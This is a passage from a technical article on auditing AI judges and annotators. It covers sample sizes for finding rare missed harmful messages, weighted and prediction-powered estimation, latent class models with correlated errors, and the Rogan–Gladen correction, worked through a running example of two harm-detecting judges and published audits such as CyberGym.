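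If reviewers found nothing harmful in the 1,000 messages, the limit would be 0.3%, or 29 harmful messages in the whole group. A's sensitivity could then be from about 74% to 87.5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews with no harmful messages found.

Many teams choose an audit size with a formula meant for a different purpose. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, uses the usual formula for estimating a proportion:

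n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The sample size n is 385 when p is 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, and the margin of error e is 5 points. Three people then listened to 385 songs and rated how well each matched a search query, without seeing the model's rating. That sample size is reasonable for checking how often a model's ratings are right overall, but not for finding rare errors. A random sample of 385 messages that neither judge flagged would contain between one and two harmful ones on average, and none about 19% of the time. A margin of 5 points on that group equals 477 messages, more than twice the number of harmful messages in the dataset.

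### Looking where errors are more likely

A team can find more errors with the same number of reviews if it has some idea where they are. It might take the messages that neither judge flagged, group them by the judges' confidence, by topic or by a third model's verdict, and review a larger share of the messages in groups that seem more likely to contain errors. The estimate remains unbiased if every message has a known chance of review above zero and the analyst weights the results accordingly.

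For example, the team could use the independent third judge, C, that joined A and B earlier. Of the 9,546 messages, C flags about 220, including 28 of the 40 harmful ones. Humans review all the flagged messages and a random 780 of the rest. The total is still 1,000 reviews, but the standard error of the estimate of A's sensitivity falls from 6.5 points to 4.0. A plain random sample would need about 2,200 reviews to match this precision.

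If C instead shares most of the other judges' errors and flags only 8 of the 40, the standard error remains about 6.5 points, so adding C gains the team nothing. The random sample of unflagged messages still keeps the estimate unbiased. Had humans reviewed only the messages that C flagged, they would have found 8 harmful ones and put A's sensitivity at 83%. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture, so the choice of C matters.

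A list of suspicious items, such as the questions Degtiarev and colleagues picked out for human review, can have a much higher error rate than the dataset as a whole. But reviewing only the listed items can't show how many errors remain in the others.

Results from an uneven sample can be badly misleading if they are not weighted. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had humans label 5,556 answers to mathematics problems. The answers came from three groups: those that every rule-based verifier accepted, those that every one rejected, and those on which the verifiers disagreed. Measured against the human labels, a verifier that requires an exact text match was 75.9% accurate, and one that ignores spacing and formatting was 89.5% accurate.

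That gap of almost 14 points can't hold for the full set of about 200,000 answers. The looser verifier accepts everything the strict one does, plus another 1.3% of all answers. The two therefore agree on 98.7% of answers, and their accuracies can differ by at most 1.3 points. The gap is larger in the sample because the sampling favoured unusual answer formats and disagreements. Xin therefore uses the labels to compare verifiers on particular types of answer and does not claim that one is best overall.

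### The CyberGym audit

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, an audit from November 2026, shows how much uncertainty a careful but small check can leave. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent reads the description of a known software flaw and tries to write an input that triggers it. The input has to crash the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed one. The audit examines whether each task's description, patch and program versions all concern the same flaw as its crash report.

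One model, deepseek-flash, labelled every task twice with the same prompt. The two runs agreed on 1,400 tasks (92.9%) and disagreed on 107, for which experts then decided the label. In four of the 107, neither run had given the right label. The team also randomly sampled 90 tasks on which the runs agreed, drawing some from each label category. Two reviewers independently examined each task without seeing the model's labels.

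| Label on which the two runs agreed | Tasks | Reviewed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed version still has a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated patch | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 2 |

Both changed labels were false alarms. In one task, the model had missed a later repair that was already in the fixed version. In the other, it had applied the description to a function that the description didn't cover.

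The raw error rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%, but the team deliberately oversampled the categories that indicate a problem. Weighting by category size gives (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, which is the earlier figure of about 12 wrong labels in 1,400.

For the largest category, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%, on the rate of wrong labels. At that limit, 85 flawed tasks would be labelled as sound, compared with the estimate of 12 wrong labels. The published total of 338 flawed tasks could therefore be too low by about a quarter. The paper warns against reading 0.85% as an upper bound.

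More reviews in the first and largest category would have been useful. The allocation rule would have assigned it nearly three times as many reviews as the second category, even if the team had expected error rates of 1% in the first and 8% in the second. The actual ratio was 40 to 25. Tasks were also examined again before the authors made a final decision when a reviewer's label contradicted the model's, but not when the labels matched. As in discrepant analysis, this second look could change the result only in the model's favour.

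### What other audits found

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used an audit to correct their published accuracy. Their dataset for Amazon has 12,726 artificial product descriptions, each with a claim such as "colour: silver" that is correct, incorrect or impossible to verify from the text. The program that generated the descriptions also supplied the labels. Seven models, each with three prompts, voted on every claim. The team accepted the 11,310 labels that matched the majority vote, and experts decided the other 1,416.

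An expert also checked 400 of the accepted claims and overturned 12 (3.0%). All 12 were among the 300 on which the 21 votes were split; the other 100 were unanimous. Unanimous claims make up about 40% of the accepted set but only a quarter of the sample, so weighting the sample to match gives an error rate of 2.37%, or about 268 wrong labels.

Counting the shared errors, 268 out of 12,726, lowers the estimated accuracy of the original labels by 2.1 points, from 92.6% to 90.5%. The same correction would lower the accuracy of the majority vote from 95.0% to 92.9%, but the paper's abstract gives only the higher figure. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of the final labels are right. Their estimate assumes no errors among the unanimous claims, where the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 3%. At that rate, the estimate would fall to 96.8%.

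Other checks found more errors. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses automatic detectors to find mistreatment in conversations with chatbots. One author read 29 messages that the detectors had cleared and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). The 29 were the first on a list of 300 and came from clusters of related messages, so the true uncertainty is greater.

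The paper calls this a bound on the detectors' false-negative rate, but that term normally means the share of all mistreatment that the detectors miss. The 13.8% is the share of cleared messages that contain mistreatment, and the miss rate can be far higher. If 13.8% of the 9,546 messages in the running example were harmful, that would be about 1,300 messages, and A's sensitivity would be below 10%.

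The error rates found in the audits described so far range from about 1% in CyberGym to 10% in the study of sycophancy in education and 14% here, so a team can't safely assume that another project's rate applies to its own.

The AudioProcessBench check covered 200 chains of reasoning about sound recordings on which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus had agreed at every step. Zhao and colleagues report only how often the two human reviewers agreed with each other, which was over 85% of the time for the type of error. The models had settled on one type for each error, so whenever the two humans chose different types, at least one of them contradicted the models. Counting the chains on which the humans overruled the models would have been much more informative. If there had been none among the 200, the rule of three would have put the error rate below 1.5%.

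### Combining human labels with a model's predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's labels for every item and a random sample of human labels to correct them:

estimate = average model label over all items + average of (human label − model label) over the reviewed items

Suppose humans label 1,000 messages drawn at random from the 10,000 and find 20 that A wrongly flagged and 6 harmful ones that A missed. A therefore overcounted harmful messages in the sample by 14, or 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 3.36% of all messages that A flagged gives an estimated harmful share of 1.96%, close to the true 2%.

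This removes A's bias but doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. In this example, the standard error is about 0.5 points, compared with 0.44 if the team ignored A and used only the 1,000 human labels. A makes more errors than there are harmful messages, so correcting for them adds noise. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a remedy: multiply the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 chosen to minimise the variance. With the best weight here, about 0.4, the team needs about a quarter fewer human labels than it would without A.

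Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of review vary from item to item. The estimate is the average over all items of

model label + (human label − model label) / chance of review

where the second term is zero for items that no human reviewed. This is a form of the doubly robust estimate described earlier, and it becomes prediction-powered inference when every item has the same chance of review. Zrnic and Candès prove that the best chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on such items. This is the allocation rule again, applied to single items instead of groups. In their experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method could save over 80% of the human labels that a simple random sample without a model would need.

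Nobody knows the size of the errors in advance, so the method uses the model's uncertainty instead. If the model gives a yes-or-no label probability p, the uncertainty is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. When the model is confident but wrong, a human is very unlikely to review the item, but the item gets a very large weight if one does. For example, a harmful message with a 1 in 1,000 chance of review would count as 1,000 harmful messages if a human reviewed it.

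Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based chance with a uniform one:

chance of review = (1 − τ) × uncertainty-based chance + τ × uniform chance

Reviewing 1,000 of the 9,546 messages that neither judge flagged gives each message a 10.5% chance of review under uniform sampling. If τ is 0.5, every message has at least a 5.2% chance, so no harmful message counts as more than about 19 messages.

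Later papers treat poor uncertainty scores as the main weakness of the method. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that they can produce noisy estimates and wide confidence intervals, and proposes a more cautious sampling rule. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn the rule from the data instead. The weakness matters especially for shared errors, because two models that confidently make the same mistake will both give it a low uncertainty score. A team auditing agreements should probably keep τ high until it has seen how well confidence predicts the errors.

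### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings when a judge scores another model's answers. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The theorem applies when answers are scored as right or wrong and humans label a random sample, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

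The saving is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. It depends on which errors the two models share. Suppose a model and a judge each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are each wrong on 100. The judge marks the model's answer correct whenever their answers match.

| Errors the judge shares with the model | Largest possible saving in human labels |
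|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 10 (independent errors) | 39% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 0% |

In the last row, the judge is still 90% accurate, but it marks all of the model's answers as correct, so it provides no information about the model's errors. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that a high agreement rate between a judge and the true scores does not guarantee any saving.

In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, the largest possible saving was usually below half, often well below. The main exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict increased the savings, but they stayed below half when the model under test was better than the judge.

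Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Sampling that favours uncertain items can also exceed the limit, so the limit doesn't contradict the 80% saving that Zrnic and Candès report. Dorner and colleagues tried one such approach, dividing the questions into groups before sampling. For the strongest models, adding a judge to that design rarely saved more than half of the human labels either.

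## Latent class models of correlated annotators

A team with no audit sample can still try to infer the true labels by fitting a latent class model to the annotators' labels. The model treats the true label as a hidden variable. The best-known version assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. When two AI judges share many errors, this version treats nearly all of their agreements as correct, much as the resolved estimate does. Other versions allow for shared errors, but a team can rarely tell from the labels alone how many there are.

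### How the model works

Dawid and Skene published the model in 1979, and Hui and Walter published a closely related one for medical tests in 1980. The unknowns are the prevalence π and each annotator's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). For the items that A flags and B clears, the model predicts

share of all items = π × Se_A × (1 − Se_B) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_A) × Sp_B

The first term covers the truly positive items, which A got right and B got wrong. The second covers the truly negative items, which B got right and A got wrong. The formulas for the other patterns have the same form, and each extra annotator adds one factor to each term. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the errors are conditionally independent. For tasks with more than two labels, Dawid and Skene replace sensitivity and specificity with a confusion matrix, a table of how often an annotator gives each label to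 items of each true class.

Analysts usually fit the model with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority vote, and calculate the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities from it.
2. For each pattern, calculate the probability that an item is positive, which is the first term of the formula divided by the sum of both terms.
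3. Recalculate the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities, counting an item with a 90% probability as nine tenths of a positive and one tenth of a negative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Without any true labels, the data don't determine which hidden class is "harmful" and which is "benign". Swapping the two classes fits the data equally well but makes accurate annotators appear nearly always wrong. Analysts choose the version in which the annotators do better than chance.

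### Whether the data can determine the answer

A model can be estimated only if the data contain at least as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. Two annotators produce four label patterns, but only three of the four shares are free to vary because they add up to 100%. The model has five unknowns, so it cannot be estimated from these shares alone.

| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
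|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 3 | 5 |
| Two annotators, disagreements adjudicated | 5 | 5 |
| Two annotators, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three annotators | 7 | 7 |
| Three annotators, disagreements adjudicated | 13 | 7 |
| Four annotators | 15 | 9 |

*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* is an example of the first row. Its two-test model of 93 wound specimens gave different accuracy estimates from different starting values, with practically the same fit each time. Adding a third test, the Gram stain, produced usable estimates, including a specificity of 100% for culture. But with three tests and seven unknowns, the data can't show whether the independence assumption behind that figure is right.

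Hui and Walter handle two tests by using two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three independent frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence, provided that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. An AI team might compare messages from two forums, one with more abuse. This would fail if the abuse on one forum were subtler and so easier to miss.

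Pereira, Louzada and colleagues (2012) extended this design to any number of tests and populations in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*. They applied it to six tests for Chagas disease in 90 Brazilian blood donors. In one version, they grouped the donors by whether an earlier antibody test had been conclusive, and one of the six tests repeated that earlier test. The repeated test is probably less accurate for donors whose earlier result was inconclusive, so the assumption that it is equally accurate in both groups is doubtful. Grouping messages by an AI judge's confidence would cause the same problem.

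Pereira and colleagues also report a false-negative rate of 0.0002% for two antibody tests from one manufacturer used together. Ninety donors are too few to measure a rate of two in a million directly. A figure that low relies on multiplying the two tests' separate false-negative rates, which is wrong if some infected people lack the antibodies that both tests look for.

### What adjudicated disagreements add

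When humans review the disagreements between two annotators, they split each of the two disagreement patterns into truly positive and truly negative items. This adds two frequencies, for a total of five, which equals the number of unknowns.

The running example of 10,000 messages can be solved by hand. Let x be the number of harmful messages among the 218 that both judges flagged, and y the number among the 9,546 that neither flagged. If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, the number of harmful messages flagged by both, multiplied by the number flagged by neither, equals the number flagged only by A multiplied by the number flagged only by B. The same holds for benign messages. The adjudicator found 20 harmful and 98 benign messages for each judge alone, so

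x × y = 20 × 20 = 400

(218 − x) × (9,546 − y) = 98 × 98 = 9,604

The solution is x = 217.0 and y = 1.8. (A second solution makes 95% of all messages harmful and both judges far worse than chance, so an analyst would reject it.)

| | Resolved | Latent class model | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful among the 218 both flagged | 218 | 217.0 | 120 |
| Harmful among the 9,546 neither flagged | 0 | 1.8 | 40 |
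| Prevalence | 2.58% | 2.59% | 2.00% |
| A's sensitivity | 92.2% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| A's specificity | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The model lowers the resolved sensitivity by just over half a point, although the error is 22 points. A model that assumes independence estimates high accuracy for two judges that rarely differ, because inaccurate judges with independent errors would disagree much more often. The EM algorithm reaches the same answer. Starting from the resolved estimates, its first round lowers A's sensitivity to 91.7%, and later rounds settle at 91.6%.

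The model has five unknowns and is fitted to five frequencies, so it reproduces every observed count exactly, including the adjudicator's labels. No goodness-of-fit test can therefore reject it, even if the model is wrong.

### A third judge

Three judges supply enough frequencies to fit the model without any human labels. Suppose that judge C from the earlier example, which is as accurate as A and B but errs independently of them, joins the panel. Solving the model for the eight patterns gives these sensitivities:

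| Judge | Estimated sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85.9% | 70% |
| B | 85.9% | 70% |
| C | 39.6% | 70% |

The model again fits perfectly. Because A and B often agree, it estimates that both are accurate and attributes C's disagreements with them to errors by C. A team that used these estimates to choose a judge would discard C, the only judge whose errors are independent.

Hui and Walter's design gives the same estimate for A and B. If the team split the messages into two groups with prevalences of 1% and 5%, and the judges behaved the same way in both, the model would again estimate their sensitivity at 85.9%, and the prevalences at 2.1% and 5.3%. A second population adds information but doesn't correct for errors the judges share within each population.

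Adjudicated disagreements are more useful with three judges than with two. Whenever B and C differ, a human reviews the message regardless of A's label, so the team can check A on all of those messages. If the errors were conditionally independent, A would flag the same share of harmful messages whichever of the other two had flagged them. In the example, A flags 36 of the 42 harmful messages that B flagged and C cleared (86%), but only 14 of the 42 that C flagged and B cleared (33%). This difference shows that A and B make many of the same mistakes.

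This check can miss dependence, because the two percentages would be equal if all three judges shared errors to the same degree. The team might still notice more unanimous labels than the model predicts, but it wouldn't know whether the extra labels were right or wrong.

### Models that allow shared errors

The simplest extension, which Vacek and later Dendukuri and Joseph used for medical tests, adds a covariance for each true class. For harmful messages, the probability that both judges flag one becomes

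Se_A × Se_B + covariance

The probability that neither judge flags one rises by the same amount, and the probabilities that only A or only B flags it each fall by that amount. A second covariance does the same for benign messages. The model for two judges then has seven unknowns, but the adjudicated disagreements still provide only five frequencies.

The next table gives four solutions for the running example. Each of them reproduces all the pattern counts and all 236 human labels exactly.

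| Covariance, harmful | Covariance, benign | Prevalence | A's sensitivity | A's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6% | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| 0 | 0.0096 | 1.6% | 85.7% | 98.0% |
| 0.110 | 0.0096 | 2.0% | 70.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.205 | 0.0017 | 4.4% | 50.0% | 98.8% |

The third row is the true one, but an analyst could identify it only by knowing the covariances from another source, such as an earlier dataset in which humans checked items on which the same two judges agreed.

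Another approach, which Qu, Tan and Kutner published in 1996, explains shared errors by the difficulty of the items. Each item has a hidden value u, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, write the model, the probability that an annotator flags a positive item is

Φ(β + σ × u)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution, β reflects the annotator's ability, and σ controls how much difficulty matters. The annotators' errors are independent once both the true label and u are fixed. The sensitivity across all items is Φ(β / √(1 + σ²)).

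In the running example, β would be about 1.04 and σ about 1.7 for harmful messages. Each judge would flag a message of average difficulty 85% of the time, a message one standard deviation easier almost 100% of the time, and a message one standard deviation harder 25% of the time. Both judges would miss many of the hard messages even though neither affects the other.

This model links all the annotators through a single difficulty value, so it can't easily describe a panel in which two judges from one developer are closely related to each other but not to a third. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares this model with a multivariate probit model, which gives each pair of tests its own correlation. The probit model is more flexible, particularly with four or more tests, but medical researchers have used the difficulty model much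 more.

In a third type, the finite mixture model, some items are so easy that every annotator always gets them right. Extra agreement therefore comes from easy items, whereas in the difficulty model it can also come from items so hard that nearly every annotator gets them wrong. Both explanations predict many unanimous labels, but they have opposite implications for accuracy.

### Models that fit equally well and disagree

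Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong kind of dependence. According to *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), their two main findings were that the estimated accuracy depends on the assumed dependence and that it is "generally nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models". Koukounari and colleagues report that later work confirmed this difficulty, and that the two forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Two models can therefore predict almost the same pattern counts but imply different error rates, even when there are more frequencies than unknowns.

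Umemneku Chikere and colleagues likewise cite studies in which models with different dependence structures all fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. An analyst who reports the best-fitting of several models may therefore be choosing between accuracy figures almost at random.

Once humans have reviewed every message that either judge flagged, the only unknown is how many harmful messages neither judge flagged. Estimates of that number can still depend heavily on the choice of assumption. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes constraints that researchers have used to estimate it. One is that the odds ratio between the two tests' results is the same for ill and healthy people. Another is that the two groups have the same ratio between how often one test is positive when the other is positive and how often it is positive overall.

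| Assumption | Missed harmful messages | A's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors on harmful messages | 3 | 86% |
| Same odds ratio for harmful and benign messages | 314 | 30% |
| Same ratio of flagging rates for harmful and benign messages | 2,781 | 5% |
| True value | 40 | 70% |

Each assumption is consistent with all 454 reviewed messages. The last two do badly because they apply the association between the judges' flags on benign messages to harmful messages, where it is far weaker.

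With real data, it can be unclear whether a model fits. Koukounari and colleagues fitted the independence, difficulty and finite mixture models to five test results from each of 258 Ugandan children, to study schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. An overall test indicated that all three models fitted poorly, but it was unreliable because only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred. Two other checks showed no clear problem. The models' prevalence estimates were similar, at 47%, 48% and 52%, but this doesn't show that any of the models is right.

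Some researchers defend the independence assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* studied several ways of identifying a gene variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. It argues that the assumption can be reasonable, especially when laboratories use different methods, but acknowledges that positive correlation would make the tests look more accurate than they are. The assumption is much harder to defend for a panel of language models, because their measured errors are strongly correlated.

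### Adding true labels for some items

In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, Albert and Dodd (2008) propose, as a compromise, finding the true class of some items and fitting the model to all of them. They call the result a semi-latent class model. An item with a known label contributes only the likelihood term for its true class, while an unlabelled item contributes the sum of the terms for both classes. Albert and Dodd apply the method to a study of digital X-rays for stomach cancer.

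Albert and Dodd considered true labels both for items chosen completely at random and for items chosen with a probability that depends on the test results. They found that true labels make it easier to choose between competing models. According to the NIH summary, even a small percentage of true labels makes the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

Reviewing only the disagreements is also a rule that depends on the results, but with two annotators it gives no basis for choosing one form of dependence over another, as the four solutions in the covariance table show.

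A few reviewed agreements can be enough to rule out independence. In the running example, the independence model predicts that about 0.46% of the messages both judges flagged are benign, but the true share is 45%. If humans reviewed ten of these messages at random, they would find at least one benign message 99.7% of the time. Estimating how many harmful messages both judges missed would still take the much larger audit described earlier. A latent class model that lets every pattern of judge labels have its own share of positives gives the Begg–Greenes estimate.

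Koukounari and colleagues simulated five tests for schistosomiasis to see how much partial labelling helps. They varied the sample size (250 or 1,000 people), the prevalence (8% or 40%) and the share of people whose true diagnosis was known (none, 20% or 50%). They generated data from each of the three models and fitted all three to every dataset.

The worst results came from simulations of 250 people at 8% prevalence, with data from the difficulty model and no true diagnoses. The average error in a test's estimated sensitivity ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. Estimated prevalence was 12.3% in one simulated dataset and 37.5% in another, instead of 8%. Fitting the correct type of model didn't solve the problem, and the three models often gave similar wrong estimates. The lack of true diagnoses mattered much more than the choice of model.

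With true diagnoses for 20% of people, the error in sensitivity fell to 10 points or less. Koukounari and colleagues therefore recommend getting true diagnoses for at least 20% of people, and ideally half, in a study of about 250. The people who get true diagnoses should be chosen at random. In a study of 1,000, they recommend 20% when prevalence is low and consider true diagnoses less important when it is high. All of this assumes that the true diagnoses are never wrong.

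Their 20% is not a general rule for AI labelling, where datasets are often much larger. In the running example it would mean reviewing 2,000 random messages, about 40 of them harmful. Estimating A's sensitivity from those labels alone would give a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the audit plan described earlier achieves the same with 1,454 reviews. A team with 200,000 messages would not need to review 20% of them, or 40,000, for the same precision.

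### Latent class models of AI judges

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) reports the most direct test on AI judges. Seven open models judged whether answers were correct on 150 items from plain VerifyBench and 100 from VerifyBench-Hard. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. Zhang and Martinez then compared the latent class estimates, which were made without the human labels, with error rates calculated from those labels.

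The analysis treated each of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set separately. The version that assumes independence produced 95% confidence intervals for the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers, and none of the 42 intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels. It also underestimated the judge's total error (the share of wrong answers accepted plus the share of right answers rejected) in all 42 cases, by a median of 31 percentage points.

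As in the running example, the cause is that a judge that misreads an answer tends to repeat the mistake, so most items receive ten identical verdicts. The model treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy. On plain VerifyBench, ten verdicts from one judge contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Zhang and Martinez's replacement is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance and estimates how much these probabilities vary. On plain VerifyBench, 19 of its 21 intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers contained the value from human labels. But the intervals were 53 points wide on average, compared with 4 points under independence, and were often too wide to show how good a judge was. On VerifyBench-Hard, 12 of 21 intervals contained the value from human labels. Most of the failures came from judges that accepted wrong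 answers at least as often as right ones, a pattern the model cannot represent without human labels.

Allowing for correlation doesn't fully remove the bias when the correlation is strong. In one simulation, the true total error was 25% and the correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.9. With ten verdicts per item, the independence model estimated the total error at about 3% on average, and the beta-binomial model at about 6%. Doubling the number of verdicts barely changed either estimate. The real correlations on plain VerifyBench ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

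In the 35 cases where the judge did better than chance, having humans label 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. Zhang and Martinez note that this overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled items to have nearly the same proportion of correct answers as the full set. The labels didn't improve the model's accuracy in identifying which of the other answers were correct.

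These results concern repeated verdicts from one model. Errors are less correlated between different models, so the bias for a mixed panel should be smaller. Kohli's simulation of independent judges tests the independence assumption on such a panel. It used confusion matrices calculated from the human labels, so it is close to the Dawid–Skene model with known error rates. The real panel's majority vote was less accurate than the simulated panel's, even after Kohli allowed for item difficulty.

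*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens the independence assumption. Its method combines labels from three or more annotators and requires independence only among items with the same true label and similar observable features, such as topic, length and writing style. It can represent these features with text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to encode meaning. For example, if two annotators both struggle with sarcasm, the method can account for their shared errors when the features identify sarcastic messages.

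The method fails if the features don't capture why the judges err together. Difficulty ratings seem to capture only part of the reason, since the ratings Zhang and Martinez collected from the judges explained at most 35% of the extra variation in the judges' errors. Text embeddings contain much more information, and Egami and Shin report that their method performed well on real data where the assumption held only approximately. They suggest using different model families and prompts, and they offer a test of the assumption for panels of four or more annotators. Passing the test would be encouraging, but Albert and Dodd's results suggest it shouldn't be treated as proof.

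*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges directly, adding terms for links between judges that might share a prompt or a weakness. This can stop a group of similar judges from counting as several independent votes. For nine judges and two true classes, a separate term for each pair in each class would add 72 unknowns. The 512 possible patterns of labels provide enough frequencies for that many unknowns, but many patterns would be rare or absent in a typical dataset.

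Some studies still use the original model. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits it to judges' yes-or-no verdicts and calculates how uncertain the inferred label is for each item. In the running example, the model would estimate a 99.5% chance that a message flagged by both judges is harmful, when in fact 55% of such messages are. A team that sent only the most uncertain items to humans would leave these messages unreviewed.

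Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the independence assumption. They prove that labels from a panel of models are then consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 100%, however many models or prompts the panel includes. The range stays this wide even if we assume that positive items receive at least as many positive labels as negative ones do. In the running example, the 236 adjudicated labels narrow it only to between 0.4% and 98.0%.

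Outside evidence about accuracy narrows it much more. If a judge flags a share w of all items, and separate tests show that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ w / a

Judge A flags 3.36% of messages. If A had a sensitivity of at least 60% and a specificity of at least 97.5% on earlier human-labelled data from a similar source, and these bounds still held, the prevalence would have to be between 0.9% and 5.6%. That range is wide, but it contains the true 2% and doesn't depend on how many errors A shares with B.

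## What biased judge accuracy does to later estimates

Once a team has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can use them to correct the judge's counts on new data that no human reviews. If those figures come from a dataset in which humans reviewed only the disagreements, their error carries over into every later estimate that uses them.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Judge A flags 3.36% of the 10,000 messages in the running example, although only 2% are harmful. A misses some harmful messages and flags some benign ones, so

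share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for the prevalence, to correct the results of medical screening tests:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and benign messages at the same rate. A's true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 98% give 0.0136 / 0.68, which is the correct 2.0%.

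Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI judges that mark a model's answers as right or wrong. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that humans have also labelled. In one of their examples, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones gives a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time. This judge's raw scores are too high for models with accuracy below 75% and too low for models with accuracy above it.

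The confidence interval has to reflect the uncertainty in the calibration set as well as in the new data:

variance ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the share of the n new items that the judge marks positive, π is the corrected prevalence, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of truly positive and truly negative calibration items. Running the judge on more items shrinks only the first term. A weak judge also inflates the variance, which quadruples when J is halved.

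In simulations with 200 calibration items, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

With a fixed budget of human labels, a team may get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the estimate corrected for judge error can be more precise. Lee and colleagues report in a conference poster that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena were accurate enough for this.

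Unlike prediction-powered inference, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the new data have a different prevalence from the calibration set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### The same correction with resolved figures

A's resolved sensitivity is 92.2% and its resolved specificity is 99.0%. With these figures, the formula turns the 3.36% into 2.58%, exactly the share of messages that the finished dataset labels harmful. Algebra guarantees this match. If an analyst measures sensitivity and specificity against a set of labels and applies the formula to the same items, the formula returns the share of positives in those labels, even if the labels are wrong. A team that tests the correction on its own dataset will therefore find perfect agreement and have no reason to suspect a problem.

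(The verified-only figures at least fail visibly. A's sensitivity and specificity on the disagreements are both 50%, so J is zero and the formula has no answer.)

The next table applies both sets of figures to new data in which A behaves as before.

| Truly harmful | A flags | Corrected with true figures | Corrected with resolved figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
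| 10% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 22.4% | 30.0% | 23.4% |

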